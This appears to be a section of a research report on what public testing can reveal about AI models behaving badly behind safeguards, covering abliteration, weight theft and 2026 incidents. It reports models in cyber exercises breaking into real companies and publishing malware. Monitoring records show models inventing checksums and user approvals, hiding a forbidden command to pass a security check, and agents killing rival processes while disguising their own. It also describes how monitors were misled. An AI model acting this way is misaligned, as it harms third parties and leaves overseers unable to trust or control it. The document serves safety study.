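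In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two open-weight models and their abliterated versions to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Abliteration is a common name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference had to be a side effect of the editing. Given the same evidence, the abliterated version of Google's Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often. Qwen's stated confidence clearly rose after abliteration, while Gemma's fell very slightly.

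The experiment shows that removing a model's refusals can change its decisions during ordinary work. But two models are too few to establish a general rule, and optimism about shares is very different from sabotage. An agent that has become more optimistic might be more willing to assume that a risky command will be fine, though nobody has shown this.

Fafuła also found that one of the stripped models came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. He discarded those results and reran the test with the correct template. An altered copy can therefore misbehave because of how it was packaged, and a tester who overlooks this may wrongly attribute the behavior to the weights.

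Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model and a copy altered not to refuse through the same scenarios, whereas only Anthropic can compare the standard Mythos 5 with its helpful-only version. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some harmful act from 1% to 2%. Many research groups could afford this, and the comparison would give far better evidence than any number of tests on the hosted service alone.

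### Stolen weights

Anthropic warned that a determined state might obtain Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. This matters partly because states are the actors most likely to have well-resourced expert teams, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such teams' work. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts, but it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

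Someone who stole the model would at first have roughly what a partner has with every filter lifted. Once the thief had retrained the model not to refuse, public jailbreak results would be irrelevant, and Anthropic's helpful-only tests would be the closest available evidence of what it could do. Those tests might still understate its abilities, because a state could train the model further for weapons work, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss to estimate the worst case.

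The thief would also get whatever the model does on its own initiative, plus any side effects of hasty retraining. The helpful-only Mythos 5 did well in its audit, but a thief would use a different retraining method, and the fellows' results suggest that the method matters a great deal. Nobody outside the thief's organisation would be able to see how the retrained model behaved.

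## Incidents and monitoring records from behind the safeguards

AI companies keep records of what their models do in internal tests and in their own staff's work, and some of these became public in 2026. We can use them to test the reasoning so far by checking whether jailbreaks, bounties or everyday use had given any warning when models caused trouble behind the safeguards.

### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

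On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own tests, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August it found a seventh run, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. According to Anthropic, a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

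All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber classifiers that protect the public products. The three models in the July report still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only variants.

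| Model | Did the public get it? | What it did outside the exercise | What it took the target to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Only the finished version | Broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Yes, with safeguards | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one; in one run, deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
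| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Yes, as Fable 5 with safeguards | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | No | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A copy of the internet, until it realised the target was real and stopped |

The operator had asked for an attack only on a fictional company, so the model did harm on its own initiative when it attacked real organisations. However, the assignment made those attacks much more likely than ordinary office work would have.

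### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 had read that the fictional company's staff would install a certain package from PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, but most providers required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, failed, and then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of these systems leaked credentials that gave the model access to a security company's database.

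Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. By September it had changed its mind about how far that excused them. Anthropic ran several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript:

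- Separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own and judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.
- Researchers replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case.
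- When a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted evidence that its situation was real, in ways that let it justify continuing, and that it had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions in any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise, so its account of its beliefs is not fully reliable.

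Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, and further proof did not change its behavior. A banner prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 never checked whether it had permission, while the other model ignored hints that the target was real, so a tester who had studied only one of them could easily have missed the other's weakness.

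### Could a public user have created the same setting?

A member of the public could not have given Fable 5 the same exercise. When Anthropic ran the three main transcripts through Fable's cyber classifiers, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions. A public tester would have been blocked or received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

This doesn't show that the classifiers can detect when an exercise turns into a real attack, because they would have stopped the legitimate exercise too, which was also hacking. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them before the model had reached the internet.

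Claude Code's auto mode is a safeguard better suited to the problem. It checks each action an agent proposes and can deny it. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks it would have stopped the first two attacks. A coding customer who turns such checks off is therefore using the model under conditions closer to those of the incidents than one who leaves them on, even though both have the same misuse classifiers.

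The public could also have tested for the underlying habit without any hacking. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated ordinary programming, data and infrastructure jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 35%, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Misuse classifiers would probably have let much of this work through, so an outsider with a Fable subscription and a well-built sandbox might have found the problem.

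Anthropic had full access to the model without filters, but its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Lifting the filters for outside testers would therefore have helped only if they had also built such an exercise.

The behaviour was easy to find once Anthropic knew what scenario to build. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. At that rate, two runs give a 97% chance of seeing such an action. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 33%, so it would take eight runs to have at least a 95% chance.

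These rates are probably higher than in real use, because the auditing model's task was to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

Ordinary evaluations also failed to show how much one of Anthropic's training choices mattered. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded on them only if it accepted failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake.

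### Incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google

In the OpenAI incident, the models broke out of their isolation by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas in Anthropic's, Claude went through a connection that someone had left open. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing to release, was not involved.

Anthropic used a simplified simulation to test whether its own models would do something similar. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and that variant attacked in 38% of runs. Testing a public model may therefore reveal little about an experimental variant with different training, even when neither has outside filters.

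OpenAI had already seen such a gap between testing and use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitors would alert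 staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff would then have to pause the run if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model, which the public could not have tested, gained limited internet access.

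CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests. The developers confirmed the incidents.

### What monitoring of internal use recorded

The incidents happened in tests designed to provoke attacks. Records of everyday work inside Anthropic are closer to public use. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic used early versions widely and used automated monitors to scan most of the internal traffic afterwards, including real work and evaluations. The monitors counted completions, meaning single responses or steps by the model.

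The model fabricated security-relevant information in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, it could not find the checksum it needed to verify that a software package was genuine, so it made up the verification. In another, it invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Pilot users also reported that, in rare cases, the model hallucinated their approval of something risky.

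The model got around restrictions at a similarly low rate. It once hid a forbidden command behind an abbreviation to get past a security check. Scripts that deleted themselves after running were rarer still, at under 0.001%, and the monitors found none that the model had hidden from the user.

One record describes a group of Mythos 5 agents solving maths problems. A setup fault had placed some of them in the same working directory, where they competed for files and limited computing resources. Many killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for example by disguising their names or launching decoys. Anthropic observed this only once. A public developer could accidentally create much the same situation by starting several Fable agents in one folder, since maths problems would be unlikely to trigger the misuse classifiers.

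#### How many sessions an outsider would need

Suppose fabrications occur in exactly 0.01% of completions, the top of Anthropic's range. A tester then needs about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 = 29,956). The number of sessions depends on how long they are and whether the faults cluster:

| Type of session | Sessions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| One completion each | 30,000 |
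| 50 completions each, faults spread evenly | 600 |
| 50 completions each, faults in bursts of ten within a session | 6,000 |
| The same bursts, but the tester notices only one burst in ten | 60,000 |

These are minimum figures, because the true rate may be well below 0.01%. If the rate is 0.001%, every number in the table is ten times as large.

Occasional fallback hardly affects the chance of finding this fault. Checking the model's work matters far more, because an invented checksum looks exactly like a real one. A large company that verifies its agents' output could probably find the fault using Fable, but a few careful reviewers trying the model for a week probably would not.

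Anthropic's monitors miss cases too. thezvi reports that in the system Anthropic described in August, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the true cases for two kinds of behaviour. If the June monitors missed half of the fabrications, the true rate could be up to 0.02% and an outsider would need half as many sessions. Anthropic later found that its offline monitor would probably have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

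### The warnings that public testing did give

Public testing had produced some evidence of the problem. Andon Labs tested the public product and published its results in June, before Anthropic had found any of the incidents. In those tests, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to consider it. Anthropic now cites that episode as an earlier example of the biased reasoning behind the PyPI attack.

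The July complaints about OpenAI's Sol deleting files concern another company's model, but they show that public users could encounter destructive shortcuts once an agent had enough permissions.

Some of the warnings closest to the later break-ins came from inside the companies. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes an earlier report on Opus 4.6. The model had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. During internal pilot use, it had also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like passwords. This behaviour is much closer to the break-ins than anything in the vending simulation, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic published it.

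Public testing therefore showed what kind of fault to expect, but gave little idea of how severe it could be. Anthropic says something similar about its own earlier findings, describing the incidents as more severe than anything in its system cards but not a new kind of misalignment. Someone who had read the Andon Labs report could reasonably have refused to give a Mythos agent broad permissions, but could hardly have predicted that it would spend more than a thousand steps trying to get malware onto a public site.

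### Disclosure, rates and the revised risk rating

Neither these incidents nor the UK AI Security Institute's July tests can predict how often a Mythos partner's agent would take similar actions. The incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need some 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But the total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of those may have given it no reason to try. Four of the six runs also came from a single exercise with an unluckily named target. In the Institute's tests, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, a rate about 1,900 times as high, but Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

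The incidents also had mixed causes. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It adds that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task is solvable and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false. It is preparing similar guidance for partners who use Mythos 5.

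Despite these uncertainties, the incidents led Anthropic to raise its official risk rating. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The summary of the June system card for Mythos 5 listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the full assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents. The system card for the 5.1 models repeats the "low" rating for catastrophic harm, which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

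The change from "very low" to "low" is modest. The ratings have no published probabilities, and they reflect monitoring and security as well as the models' own behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. He considers "low" the minimum and leans towards "medium".

Mythos 5's weights did not change between June and August, but Anthropic learned more about them, and about its own ability to notice trouble, from records that no outsider could see. Companies also decide which of these records to publish, so a developer that has reported no incidents may have safer models or may not have looked for any.

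thezvi's sharpest objection concerns the searching. Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on the claim that its monitoring would catch a model behaving badly, yet it did not notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either. The January incident stayed undiscovered in Anthropic's own transcripts until August.
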